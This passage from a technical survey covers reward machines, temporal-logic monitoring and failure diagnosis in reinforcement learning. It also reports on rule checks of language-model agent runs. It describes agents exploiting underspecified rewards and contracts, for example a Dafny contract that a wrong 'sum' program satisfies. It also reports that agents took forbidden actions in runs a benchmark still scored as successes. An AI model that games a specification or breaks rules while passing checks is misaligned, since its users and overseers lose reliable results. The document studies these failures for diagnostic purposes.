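to the reward for every step. Suppose Φ is 0 for *No coffee*, 0.5 for *Has coffee* and 0 at the end of the run, with γ = 0.9. Picking up the coffee then earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. A run that gets coffee on its second move and reaches the office on its fourth looks like this:

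| Move | Machine state afterwards | Original reward | Added by shaping | Total | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Has coffee | 0 | +0.45 | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| 3 | Has coffee | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.0405 |
| 4 | end | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3645 |

The discounted totals add up to 0.729, which is also the return without shaping (0.9³). If the robot instead breaks a decoration on the third move, shaping subtracts 0.5. After discounting, this loss is 0.405, which cancels what the robot gained from the coffee, so the failed run is still worth 0.

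The terms cancel because each intermediate potential occurs twice in the sum. The step into a state at time t adds γᵗΦ, and the step out of it subtracts γᵗΦ. After T steps, all that remains is

shaped return = original return − Φ(start) + γᵀΦ(end).

The last term disappears if the potential at the end is 0, and it shrinks to 0 in an infinite run with bounded potentials. In both cases, every policy's return from a given start changes by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But if runs could stop early with Φ(end) still at 0.5, the agent would earn reward for merely holding the coffee when time ran out.

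Toro Icarte and colleagues take the theorem from a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues and compute potentials automatically. They treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose the next label, and calculate the best return from each machine state. With γ = 0.9, this gives 0.9 for *No coffee* and 1 for *Has coffee*. They then negate these values, which they say encourages progress. In the coffee machine it has the opposite effect, because breaking a decoration without coffee would immediately give the agent a reward of 0.9. Without the minus sign, the reward would be −0.9. The optimal policies are the same either way, but a poor potential can still mislead the agent while it learns.

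Simple bonuses for progress lack the cancellation property. Suppose the robot can choose between two coffee stations. If it uses the first, it gets coffee on move 2 and reaches the office on move 12. If it uses the second, it gets coffee on move 5 and reaches the office on move 8. Without a bonus, the returns are 0.31 and 0.48, so the second station is better. If the robot gets a flat bonus of 1 for picking up coffee, and nothing is subtracted later, the returns become 1.21 and 1.13, so the first station has the higher return.

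A hierarchical method in the same paper has this weakness. It trains a separate sub-policy for each transition of the machine and gives a bonus when the machine makes that transition. The sub-policy for fetching coffee learns to go to the nearest station, even if another is closer to the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that the method can settle on a suboptimal solution even in a small grid.

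Shah and colleagues reward the agent for progress along automaton cycles that include an accepting state. Some cycles are impossible in the environment, such as one that requires being in the yellow and green zones at once, so after each episode their method selects the cycle on which the agent got furthest and rewards progress along it. They prove, without relying on cancelling potentials, that under certain assumptions the resulting policy satisfies the formula with near-optimal probability.

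Shah and colleagues also prove that the formula takes priority over the competing reward if the formula's weight is large enough. The required weight depends on the gap between the optimal policies and the next-best policy. If this gap is 0.1, the competing reward ranges from 0 to 1, and γ is 0.99, the weight must exceed 1 / (0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000. In practice the gap is unknown, so they tune the weight by experiment.

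### Robustness as reward

STL robustness measures how far a run is from satisfying the formula, so it seems to offer a richer reward than acceptance, but the minimums in its definition mean that it often reflects only the worst part of the run. Suppose a robot must reach A, reach B and keep away from people, and a run has margins of −4, −1 and 2, which gives a robustness of −4. If the robot learns to reach B and raises that margin to 1, the robustness is still −4, so the agent gets no signal that it has improved. The score is also a single number for the whole run, so the agent can't tell which actions to credit.

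A high average robustness doesn't imply a high probability of success either. A policy that satisfies the formula with robustness 5 in 40% of runs and violates it with robustness −1 in the rest averages 1.4, which is higher than the average of a policy that always satisfies it with robustness 1. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* therefore maximises the probability of satisfaction instead.

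### Giving each subgoal a time

*TGPO*, or Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025), replaces most of the robustness signal with rewards for individual stages. An STL formula usually leaves the timing open. For example, "Reach A and reach B within 160 steps" doesn't specify which comes first. Fixing the times, such as A at step 35 and B at step 120, turns the task into a sequence of ordinary navigation problems.

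The method's upper level proposes a time for each subgoal, and its lower level trains one policy that receives these times as input. The agent's state also includes the current time, the number of subgoals completed and a flag for each prohibition. During training, the method tries some subgoal times chosen at random, some that have worked well before, and some for which a network called the critic predicts a high return.

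The lower level earns reward for being close to the current subgoal, for completing subgoals, and for finishing without a violation. It is penalized at every step after breaking a prohibition, and it still receives the robustness score at the end. The rewards for proximity and progress are not potential differences, so they can change which policy is best. In three of the five test environments, the reward for completing a subgoal was 20 and the penalty for breaking a prohibition was 3 per step. Near the end of a run, an agent would therefore gain by crossing a forbidden region if that were the only way to reach a subgoal.

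The test environments ranged from a moving point to a simulated four-legged robot, with ten formulas in each and seven random seeds. The full method had a higher overall success rate than five alternatives, improving on the best of them by an average of 31.6%. It succeeded in 86.5% of cases with a simulated quadrotor and 61.6% with the four-legged robot, where most of the alternatives were below 10%. In the simplest environment its advantage was small, at 87.5% against 84.1%. The comparison favoured the alternatives in one respect. Meng and colleagues gave each of them ten attempts per starting state and counted the most robust one, but gave their own method a single attempt.

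They also removed parts of the reward in the simplest environment:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness only | 11.7% |
| Robustness and penalty for violations | 46.9% |
| Robustness, penalty and progress | 49.8% |
| Robustness, penalty and distance to the subgoal | 84.6% |
| All parts | 89.0% |

Most of the gain came from the penalty and the distance reward, but the distance reward worked only when the state also included the time, progress and flags. Without them, the same combination of robustness, penalty and distance succeeded in 11.4% of cases.

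Meng and colleagues give no guarantee that training converges to the best policy. Their implementation handles neither "or" nor requirements that something keep happening, and they tested at most five time variables.

### Keeping a timer for each deadline

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* adds clocks to the automaton. Suppose a robot must stay near a target and, whenever it leaves the area, return within one second. The machine starts with a weight of 1 in an accepting state, and at every step it gives a reward of 0.1 times the weight in accepting states. If the robot is outside the area at one observation, the machine splits the weight in half. One half stays in the accepting state to track further departures, while the other goes to a new entry with its own timer, so the reward falls to 0.05. If the robot returns in time, the second half becomes accepting again and the reward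 returns to 0.1. If it is late, that half is lost permanently, and the agent can receive at most 0.05 per step from then on.

The agent therefore learns of a departure at once and can recover the lost reward by meeting the deadline. Its state includes the list of timers, so the reward now depends only on what the agent can observe. The machine also blurs the boundary of the target area by counting a robot just inside as partly outside, which encourages the robot to keep some distance from the edge.

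The experiments covered five simulated control tasks, including a cart with a pole and a robotic hand, each run with five random seeds. The easier formula required the agent to reach a region on one side, then one on the other, while staying within outer limits. The harder one also required a return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. For comparison, other agents received robustness as their reward and used either a window of up to 500 past observations or a recurrent network as memory.

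Agents using the new machine soon satisfied the easier formula in every evaluation run, and the alternatives matched them in only one environment. When the deadline was added, the alternatives did much worse, but agents using the machine still succeeded in all or nearly all runs. A version without the blurred boundary succeeded about as often but by smaller margins, so the timers and acceptance reward seem to account for most of the success.

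The comparison leaves out TGPO, and the formulas involved only a single horizontal position. The published learning curves also use a filter that keeps the highest recent values, which makes training look steadier than it was.

The theoretical guarantee is narrow as well. A policy with a return of 1 is certain to satisfy the formula, but a return of 1 requires the full reward at every step from the start. A task such as "reach A, then B" begins in a state that isn't accepting, so its return is always below 1. The machine can also run out of memory if many deadlines are pending at once. In the experiments it could hold 50 entries, and any further ones were treated as failures.

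## Finding where and why a run failed

A zero reward or a negative robustness score shows that a run failed, but to fix the policy, a developer also needs to know when the run broke the formula, which clause it broke, and which earlier decision made that unavoidable. A monitor gives the time and the clause directly. The decision is harder to find because it depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which a recording of one run doesn't show. Finding it takes a model of the environment or a counterfactual test, such as restoring an earlier state in a simulator and trying another action.

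### A failed run, clause by clause

Suppose an inspection robot drives towards a wall and must satisfy three clauses joined by "and":

- **Distance:** G(gap > 3), so it always stays more than 3 metres from the wall.
- **Speed:** G(speed < 6), in metres per second.
- **Photo:** F(gap < 5), so it comes close enough to photograph the wall.

Every second, the robot raises or lowers its speed by 1 metre per second or keeps it the same, then travels at that speed until the next second. It can't reverse. The table's last column shows where the robot would stop if it braked from that moment on.

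| Second | Action just taken | Speed | Gap | Final gap if it only brakes from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3 | 25 | 22 |
| 1 | speed up | 4 | 21 | 15 |
| 2 | speed up | 5 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | hold | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | brake | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | brake | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | brake | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | brake | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | brake | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The distance clause has robustness 1 − 3 = −2, because "always" takes the lowest value over the run. The speed clause has 6 − 5 = 1, and the photo clause has 5 − 1 = 4, because "eventually" takes the highest. The whole formula has robustness min(−2, 1, 4) = −2, which comes from the distance clause. The run first breaks that clause at second 6, when the gap shrinks to 2 metres.

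The clause that sets the total may not be the only one violated. If the speed limit were 4.5, the speed clause would also be violated, with robustness −0.5, but a developer who looked only at the minimum would miss it. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) builds on a diagnosis method that avoids this by following every violated clause down to its inequalities. The method returns each inequality that makes the formula false, along with the moments when it does so. For the robot under its original speed limit, these are "gap > 3" at seconds 6, 7 and 8.

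An early violation can also hide a later one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that must keep its speed below 10. It exceeds the limit at time 20, is 5 over at time 30, drops below the limit at 35 and exceeds it again from 40 to 45. A classic monitor tracks the highest robustness that any continuation of the run could still achieve. This number can never rise, so it stays at −5 from time 30 onwards and shows neither the recovery nor the second violation. Zhang and colleagues instead check whether each new moment adds to the violation, which separates the two episodes. They also measure how close each moment is to adding to the violation, so a driver can see the speed approaching the limit.

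They call this "causation", but it identifies the measurements that make the formula false, not the decision that led to them. In the robot's run, the earliest such measurement is at second 6, when the robot had already been braking for three seconds.

### The last state from which safety was possible

To find the decision that made the violation unavoidable, one steps backwards from the violation and checks at each point whether the robot could still have kept its distance. At speed v, the robot needs v(v − 1)/2 metres to stop under full braking. At second 3, it needs 10 metres and has 11, so even with full braking it ends up 1 metre from the wall. At second 2, it also needs 10 metres but has 16, so it could still have stopped 6 metres away.

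The state at second 2 is therefore the last one from which the robot could have stayed safe, and its mistake was to hold its speed there. If it had braked to 1 metre per second and then crept forward, it would have been 4 metres from the wall at second 8 and satisfied all three clauses. The actions just before the violation were the best ones available, so punishing them would wrongly teach the agent to avoid them.

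An ordinary monitor can't detect the problem at second 3 because it doesn't account for the fact that the robot can't stop instantly. Its verdict stays "unknown" until second 6. Adding the braking rule to the monitor leads to the same backward calculation used to build a shield, and that shield would have blocked the decision to hold the speed.

The answer depends on the model's accuracy. If the robot could brake twice as hard as it does in the model, the last safe state would be at second 4 instead. The best place to intervene may also be earlier than the last chance to avoid a violation, since this robot could have avoided the tight situation by not speeding up.

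*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) looks for such states without a model. It calls a state "bad" if every policy leads from it to an unsafe state with probability 1. A "boundary state" is one that isn't bad but has an action that may lead to a bad state. A depth-first search in a simulator tries actions, backs up whenever it reaches an unsafe state, and stops once it finds a run that completes the task. If the search had to back up to a state on this run, that state serves as a boundary state.

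The program then replays the recorded actions up to a boundary state, or to a few steps before or after it, and hands control to the trained agent. Each test runs several times because the environment and the agent may behave randomly. Tappler and colleagues applied the method to deep Q-learning agents playing Super Mario Bros. The method tests how an agent copes with dangerous situations, so it doesn't need to start from a failed run. But the same replay could be used to test alternative actions along a recorded failure.

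Randomness makes both the search and its definitions less reliable. To see an outcome of probability 0.1 with 90% confidence, the program has to repeat an action 22 times. If a search depends on ten such outcomes, the chance of seeing them all is only about 35%. The definition of a bad state also excludes a state from which even the best policy crashes 99% of the time. In such environments, a risk threshold would be more useful than requiring a crash to be certain.

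*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also objects that the search has to find a single run that solves the task and passes through boundary states leading to all the unsafe states. In a complex environment, one successful run is unlikely to pass near every unsafe state.

### Counterexamples to a risk limit

If a specification allows accidents with a probability of up to 20%, a single accident doesn't violate it, so a counterexample has to be a set of runs whose combined probability exceeds that limit.

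In the earlier example with three states in a row, an agent that takes both risky actions has a total risk of 0.271, made up of 0.1 in the first state, 0.09 in the second and 0.081 in the third. The two most likely accidents together are still within the limit, so a counterexample needs all three. Replacing either risky action with the cautious one would meet the limit, so it makes little sense to call one of them the cause.

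Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, use such counterexamples as practice environments. Their agent starts with no knowledge of the hazards and alternates between exploring the real environment and practising offline:

1. While the agent explores, a statistical test tracks how often it enters an unsafe state. Once the test has at least 50 samples, it can interrupt exploration if the violation rate appears to exceed the limit.
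2. The program groups the visited states into boxes and estimates the transition probabilities between them. Every known unsafe state lies in a box marked unsafe, though such a box may also contain some safe states.
3. An optimisation program searches for the smallest part of this model in which the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds the limit. It then excludes some of the choices it used and searches again, to find different counterexamples.
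4. The agent practises inside these small models by replaying recorded transitions. It gets a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state, which lowers its estimates for the actions that led there.

The safety requirement must hold for every possible policy, so a counterexample shows one way to exceed the limit, which may not be what the agent did. To keep the practice relevant, the optimisation favours actions the agent currently rates highly. The method never blocks an action, so the agent can still repeat a mistake.

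Ji and Filieri tested the method in two discrete environments and two continuous ones, with ten runs each. For comparison, they used ordinary Q-learning or a deep Q-network and, where it was applicable, the logically constrained method of Hasanbeig and colleagues. The table shows the share of safe exploration:

| Environment | Required | Ordinary learning | Logically constrained | With counterexamples |
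|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete grid | 80% | 29.9% | 38.7% | 57.2% |
| Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes | 65% | 33.9% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Continuous grid | 80% | 54.8% | not tested | 68.7% |
| Mars rover | 80% | 68.1% | not tested | 77.5% |

Counterexamples helped in every environment, but none of these overall rates reaches the requirement, although Ji and Filieri report that their agents reached it faster during training than the others. In their results, violations fell by about 29% on average compared with ordinary learning. Their abstract gives the reduction as 40.3%, but that figure is the average relative increase in the safety rate. Rewards were slightly higher than with ordinary learning in three environments and lower in the Mars task, at 0.86 against 0.947.

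Finding a counterexample took little computation, averaging between 0.08 and 3.87 seconds on a laptop, and each practice phase used between 6 and 21 counterexamples. However, the comparison doesn't include an agent that simply replays its recorded accidents with a penalty, so it's unclear how much the minimal counterexamples contribute.

Ji and Filieri prove that learning converges to a maximum-reward policy that meets the safety requirement, if one exists. If none exists, the agent's estimates may oscillate between reward and safety, and it may still settle on an unsafe policy. The boxes can also lead the program to mark a narrow gap between two hazards as unsafe, which may discourage the agent from using the gap even if the best route runs through it.

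### Searching recordings with a temporal query

A developer may notice strange behaviour without knowing what triggers it. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search for video clips of an agent by describing what should happen in them. The user chooses a start state, an end state and, if needed, a constraint on what happens in between. In a highway simulation, for example, the user can request clips in which the car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another car throughout.

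The tool translates these choices into an LTLf formula, so the user doesn't have to write one. An automaton reads each recording forwards until it finds the end of a matching clip, then a reversed automaton reads backwards to find the start. The tool needs no access to the agent's internals, but an expert must define the propositions in the menus.

Amitai and colleagues tested the tool in two user studies. In the first, 40 people recruited online learned the interface and answered six multiple-choice questions that asked them to match queries with clips or written descriptions. The researchers excluded two participants who finished unusually quickly. On four of the six questions, about 90% of answers were correct, compared with 25% for guessing. Most errors came from ignoring the constraint or confusing "behind" with "in front of". People without training in logic could therefore understand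 these queries, but this study didn't test whether they could diagnose anything.

In the second study, 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to work out what triggered a fault that researchers had planted in a simulated car. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then started trying to hit other cars. Participants saw two clips of the fault, proposed possible triggers and used a tool to test their ideas. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five used HIGHLIGHTS, which automatically selects important moments and doesn't accept queries.

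| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before using the tool, out of 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score, out of 3 | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| People who gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |

With ASQ-IT, participants could look for evidence against their own ideas. One participant suspected the correct combination and asked for clips in which the car was above another car but in a different lane. This approximates a counterfactual test, but it only works for situations that were recorded. Three of the five people using HIGHLIGHTS replaced the correct trigger with a more general, only partly correct one, and several complained that they couldn't get the clips they needed.

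The groups are too small for firm conclusions. If the tools were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to ASQ-IT about 32% of the time. The task also suited ASQ-IT, because its menus already contained the two propositions that made up the trigger. A fault that depended on the car's exact speed would have been much harder to find. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, that they used only one environment, and that they showed the benefit only for graduate students.

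### Formulas that tell good policies from bad

With ASQ-IT, the user has to form the hypothesis. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) presents PriTL, a program that automates this step. Given a set of good policies and a set of bad ones, PriTL looks for a short formula that holds for every good policy and no bad one.

PriTL needs a model of the environment's transition probabilities. It goes through LTL formulas from short to long and computes the probability that each policy satisfies them. Suppose every good policy avoids holes with a probability of at least 0.9, and every bad policy does so with a probability of at most 0.6. PriTL then returns P>0.75(G not hole), with the threshold halfway between the two. The difference must be more than 0.05, so that PriTL doesn't report trivial differences. If no single formula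 works, it tries combinations with "and" and "or".

In one Frozen Lake test, ten good policies had learned to reach a campsite while avoiding holes, and ten bad ones had learned only to reach the campsite. PriTL returned P>0.76(G not hole) in under two seconds. This formula correctly identifies what the bad policies lack, but it doesn't fully describe good behaviour, since a policy that avoids holes but never heads for the campsite also satisfies it. When the bad examples included policies trained only to avoid holes, PriTL returned a formula that required reaching the campsite without entering a hole first. The formula therefore depends on which bad policies the developer supplies.

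Short formulas can also omit something important. For the task "visit campsite a, then b", PriTL compared well-trained policies with poorly trained ones. With ten policies in total, it returned a formula that required only reaching b. With more policies, the formulas required reaching both a and b, but none required reaching a first. The program did not look for longer formulas because these already separated the policies in the sample.

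If PriTL finds no difference, it has ruled out only the formulas within its search limits. In a test on two versions of a secret-sharing protocol, it found a difference when the parties exchanged up to five secrets, but not when they exchanged more. With more than five, the versions may still differ in a way that takes a longer formula to express or changes the probabilities by less than 0.05.

Roy and colleagues call the formulas concise and interpretable, and limit the nesting of temporal operators because deeply nested formulas are hard to read. They didn't test whether people can understand the formulas or use them to find faults or predict what a policy will do.

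### Checking the runs of language-model agents

Agents based on language models work through long sequences of messages and tool calls, but their developers often learn only whether a run succeeded or failed. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked such runs against explicit rules. It used 359 runs from the retail part of τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer requests. Four agents produced these runs, of which 265 succeeded and 94 failed.

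The researchers wrote five LTLf specifications. One lets an agent change an order only if the order's status allows it, and another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. The other three cover matching lists of replacement items, permitted quantities and the availability of replacements. For each specification, a monitor reads the tool calls and replies and records the step where the run breaks the rule. If the agent never retrieved the information needed to judge a call, the verdict is "unknown".

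The specifications flagged 19 of the 94 failures and 21 of the 265 successes. They missed 80% of the failures, and more than half of the runs they flagged had succeeded. The detection rate would probably be lower on new failures, because Huang and colleagues derived the specifications by inspecting these same 94. A run also passes any specification about a kind of call it never makes.

The five specifications miss failures partly because they all prohibit something, while many agents fail by leaving something out. In one task, a customer wanted to return a bookshelf and a puzzle, among other requests. In the failed run, the agent looked up the order at step 12 but never submitted the return. A formula of the form "eventually return both items" exposes this omission, but someone has to write it for that task. Such failures appear to be common. In 90 of 125 sampled failed τ²-Bench runs, AI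 reviewers found that the agent had fixed one problem but left another necessary condition unmet.

The flagged successes show that a correct result doesn't prove the agent followed the rules. In five of the 21 runs, the software rejected no calls, so a forbidden action went through and the benchmark still counted the run as a success. In the other 16, the software rejected at least one call. A developer would probably want to know about both groups, but the five are more serious because the software didn't enforce the rules.

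One pair of runs shows the difference between the clause an agent broke and the decision that caused the failure. A customer wanted to return two items and exchange a pair of boots from the same order, and preferred the exchange if only one request was possible. The shop's policy allows returns and exchanges only for delivered orders, and accepting either request changes the order's status, so the order no longer qualifies for the other. The failed agent submitted the return at step 11, and the software accepted it. At step 12, the agent requested the exchange, which broke the order-status clause, and the software rejected it.

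The monitor correctly reports that step 12 broke the order-status rule. But the attempt at step 12 did no damage, and the mistake was the return at step 11, which the rule allowed. No available operation could restore the order's status afterwards, so the state just before step 11 was the last from which the agent could have given the customer the preferred outcome. A second agent made the exchange first and then broke the same rule by attempting the return, yet its run counted as a success. Explaining why only one of them failed requires knowing the customer's preference as well as the rule.

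Huang and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict failures from the steps so far. With a target false-alarm rate of 10% on successful runs, it flagged between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs on average, depending on the benchmark. The network can flag failures that break no written rule, but its risk score can't be used to identify a broken clause. To make the warnings easier to inspect, they learned a small automaton from the same data, with a risk estimate for each state. In one run, an agent repeated the same refusal six times. Of three versions of the automaton trained with different random seeds, two raised an alarm at step 1 and the third only when the run ended, so the time of an alarm is weak evidence about which step went wrong.

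## Failures caused by the formula or its labels

A monitor evaluates a run using the formula and the labels it receives. If either is wrong, an agent may fail even though its learning algorithm works well, or earn full reward for behaviour nobody wanted. More training doesn't correct the error, and may only make the agent better at exploiting it.

### Formulas too coarse to learn from

Suppose a robot has to enter a middle zone and then reach a goal, but one corner of the zone is a pit with no way out. The formula "reach the middle zone, then reach the goal" correctly describes this task, but driving into the pit completes the first stage just as well as entering any other part of the zone. An agent that learns the two stages separately may therefore learn to drive into the pit, where it can't complete the second.

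*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that rewrites such formulas. It works on SpectRL, a fragment of LTL for finite tasks. A SpectRL formula can require the agent to reach a region, to stay within safe states on the way, to complete several tasks in order, or to complete one of several alternatives. Each formula corresponds to a graph whose nodes are regions. Each edge is a stage where the agent must get from one region to the next without leaving a set of safe states.

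AutoSpec finds and repairs the edge that blocks learning in four steps:

1. An existing algorithm learns a separate policy for each edge.
2. AutoSpec looks for an edge whose policy succeeds less often than a threshold the user has chosen.
3. It runs that policy many times and records which states the runs visited and whether they succeeded.
4. It uses these records to try several changes to the edge, starting with the most local, and trains a new policy for each. It keeps the first change that lifts the success rate above the threshold, then updates the graph and relearns the policies.

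AutoSpec makes the first two changes in the table together, then tries the rest in the order listed. The last column gives the success rate before and after each change, in small tests with nine rooms. A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains a set of points, like a rubber band stretched around pins.

| Change | How AutoSpec computes it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower target region | Keeps the part of the target inside the convex hull of the target states that runs reached | 15% → 85% |
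| Added safety constraint | Forbids the convex hull of the last few states before each violation | 30% → 75% |
| Waypoint | Adds an intermediate region around the midpoints of successful runs | 20% → 90% |
| Narrower starting region | Draws a flat boundary between successful and failed starting points and keeps the successful side | 40% → 80% |
| Alternative path | Adds an edge to another region that already leads to the target | 0% on the direct path; no final figure |

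In the pit example, AutoSpec can narrow the starting region of the second stage to the part of the middle zone from which runs reached the goal. The first stage must then end in that part, so the robot no longer gets any reward for driving into the pit.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined formula also satisfies the original. A run that reaches a shrunken target or avoids an enlarged forbidden region also reaches the original target or avoids the original forbidden region. Narrowing a stage's starting region has the same effect as shrinking a target, because that region is the previous stage's target. When a waypoint is added, a run must obey the original safety constraint both before and after it, so the run still completes the original stage. On an alternative path, the second leg must obey the original edge's constraint as well as its own, so the path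 is a valid but indirect way of completing the original edge.

So a policy satisfies the original formula at least as often as it satisfies the refined one. But the implication alone doesn't make a refinement useful. The formula "false", for example, implies every other formula, but no agent can satisfy it. AutoSpec therefore has to train a policy to find out whether a refinement helps.

The proof also shows which faults AutoSpec can't repair. If the designer forgot to forbid entering an occupied conference room, a run through that room may satisfy both the original formula and the refined one.

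### How well the refinements worked

Each test in the table contained the fault that the matching change repairs, so the results show that the changes work but not how often such faults occur. The experiments also didn't follow the published procedure exactly. Ambadkar and colleagues set the threshold to 99%, but none of the final rates reached it, so they evidently kept changes that improved the success rate without meeting the threshold.

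A harder test used 100 rooms, with doors and regions placed at random for each of five seeds. Without refinement, DiRL, an algorithm that learns the edges in order of estimated difficulty, completed the task about 20% of the time. AutoSpec raised this to about 60% according to the main text, or about 50% according to the appendix. Success on the most difficult edges rose from below 20% to above 90% according to the main text, but the appendix reports a rise from 10–15% to 50–70% for the most common bottleneck. The overall success rate is the product of the success rates of the edges on the best path, so even four edges at 90% would give only 66%. Training took an average of 390 seconds with AutoSpec and 240 seconds without it.

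AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. When Ambadkar and colleagues combined it with LSTS, an algorithm that spreads its training over all edges at once, several edges in a 100-room task had a success rate of zero and AutoSpec couldn't refine them. It is therefore least useful when the formula blocks learning completely. Its simple shapes can also include hazards. For example, if runs reach a target region on both sides of a pit, the convex hull of the reached states includes the pit.

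### Small label errors add up

AutoSpec redraws the regions that define the labels, but it assumes that the robot can tell which region it is in. A real detector sometimes gets this wrong. Suppose a detector misses a hazard 1% of the time. If the robot makes 100 independent checks with a hazard present, the probability of at least one miss is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To keep this probability below 5%, the detector would have to miss no more than about one hazard in 2,000. This calculation assumes the misses are independent, which may not be true of a real sensor. A camera that can't detect glass will miss the same glass wall on every visit, even if its average miss rate is low.

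An automaton can make a single labeling error permanent. In the earlier grid, a false alarm from the hole detector sends the automaton to *trap* for the rest of the run. If each harmless step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of runs with 100 such steps would count as failures. If the detector misses the hole, the agent earns full reward for the route through it.

False alarms are especially misleading when the event is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) calculates this effect for a version of the earlier coffee task. Two of the grid's 108 cells contain coffee machines, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee. If the robot visited every cell once, the sensor would fire an average of 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 times at coffee machines and 106 × 0.01 = 1.06 times elsewhere.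 The probability that the robot has found coffee when the sensor fires is therefore 1.98 / 3.04, or 65%.

### Learning a reward machine from noisy labels

Prob-IRM, the method of Parac and colleagues, keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine. After the sensor fires once, it assigns about 65% to *Has coffee* and 35% to *No coffee*, whereas an ordinary reward machine would move to *Has coffee* immediately. The policy, trained with PPO, takes these probabilities and the robot's position as input. The reward for each step is the increase in the probability that the task is complete, minus the increase in the probability that it has failed, plus a potential-based shaping term.

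Prob-IRM also has to learn the machine itself, because nobody gives it the task's structure:

1. After each run, it generates ten possible versions of what happened by drawing each event at random according to its probability. It then removes empty labels and consecutive repetitions.
2. It marks each version as a success, a failure or unfinished. Versions that occur often get more weight, and a correction keeps the most common type of outcome from dominating.
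3. A logic-based learning program called ILASP searches for the machine with the lowest total cost, which is the size of the machine plus the weights of the examples it gets wrong. It can therefore ignore a rare version, which probably contains a sensor error, if explaining it would make the machine too complicated.
4. Prob-IRM compares its final beliefs with the actual outcomes of later runs. If they match poorly on average, it learns a new machine and restarts policy training.

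A policy that follows the current machine soon produces very similar runs, so Prob-IRM also derives examples from that machine to avoid losing rare but valid routes.

Prob-IRM relies on the agent always knowing when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, for instance because a person checks. If an accident were missed, Prob-IRM would learn the wrong reward machine.

Parac and colleagues tested it on three tasks in the office grid and three in WaterWorld, where the agent must touch moving balls in the right order. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the task of collecting coffee and mail in any order, where two were. They set the "confidence" of these sensors, the probability that the event is real when the sensor fires, to 100%, 90% or 80%. Confidence is different from accuracy on each check. With two coffee machines among 108 cells,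 a sensor with 80% confidence is right in 99.5% of checks, so the noise was milder than it would be with 80% accuracy.

Prob-IRM solved all six tasks at 100% and 90% confidence. It eventually performed about as well as an agent with a correct, hand-written reward machine, though it often took longer. At 80% it solved five tasks but did worse at visiting four places in sequence because of one difficult seed. An earlier method that treats every label as correct did well in most tasks without noise but much worse with noise. A policy that used a recurrent network as memory instead of a reward machine failed or was inconsistent on the office tasks, and learned more slowly or not at all in WaterWorld.

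Further tests showed how far this robustness extends:

- **Longer tasks.** At 80% confidence, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places, began to do worse at four and dropped sharply at five. Parac and colleagues explain that error-free records of success become exponentially rarer. If each required detection is right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51% of runs, but all five in only 33%.
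- **More noisy sensors.** When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine outperformed the hand-written one. With the hand-written machine, repeated false detections could build up so much belief in success that the run stopped early.
- **Trained detectors.** When simple trained classifiers replaced the artificial sensors, Prob-IRM did slightly worse than the hand-written machine, and neither reached the best performance. The detector for decorations, which the robot must not step on, was the least reliable. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, averaged 0.59 out of 1.

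Repeated readings can also make Prob-IRM's beliefs too strong. If the robot stays in one cell and the coffee sensor fires three times, the belief in *Has coffee* rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%. The calculation treats every reading as new evidence, even if all three have the same cause. Parac and colleagues saw little effect of this in their experiments, but they didn't correct for it.

Even with perfect sensors, the learned reward machine can leave out part of the task. Suppose the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine. Every successful run then includes both, and Prob-IRM learns a reward machine that requires only reaching the office. This reward machine fits all the recorded runs, but if someone opened a second door to the office, it would accept a run in which the robot arrived without coffee.

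### Meeting the contract without doing the task

People also leave things out of specifications, and an agent that learns from reward can find these omissions. One example is program verification, where a formal check supplies the reward much as it does in logic-guided reinforcement learning, although the contracts describe inputs and outputs rather than events over time.

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, "requires" clauses state what a method may assume about its inputs, and "ensures" clauses state what must be true of its output. The verifier tries to prove that the code meets this contract for every permitted input. *SpecRL* (2026) includes a Dafny method that should find the largest number in a list of natural numbers, but its contract ensures only that the result is at least as large as every element. A method that returned the sum of the list would also satisfy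 this contract, even though it would return 10 instead of 5 for the list 2, 5, 3.

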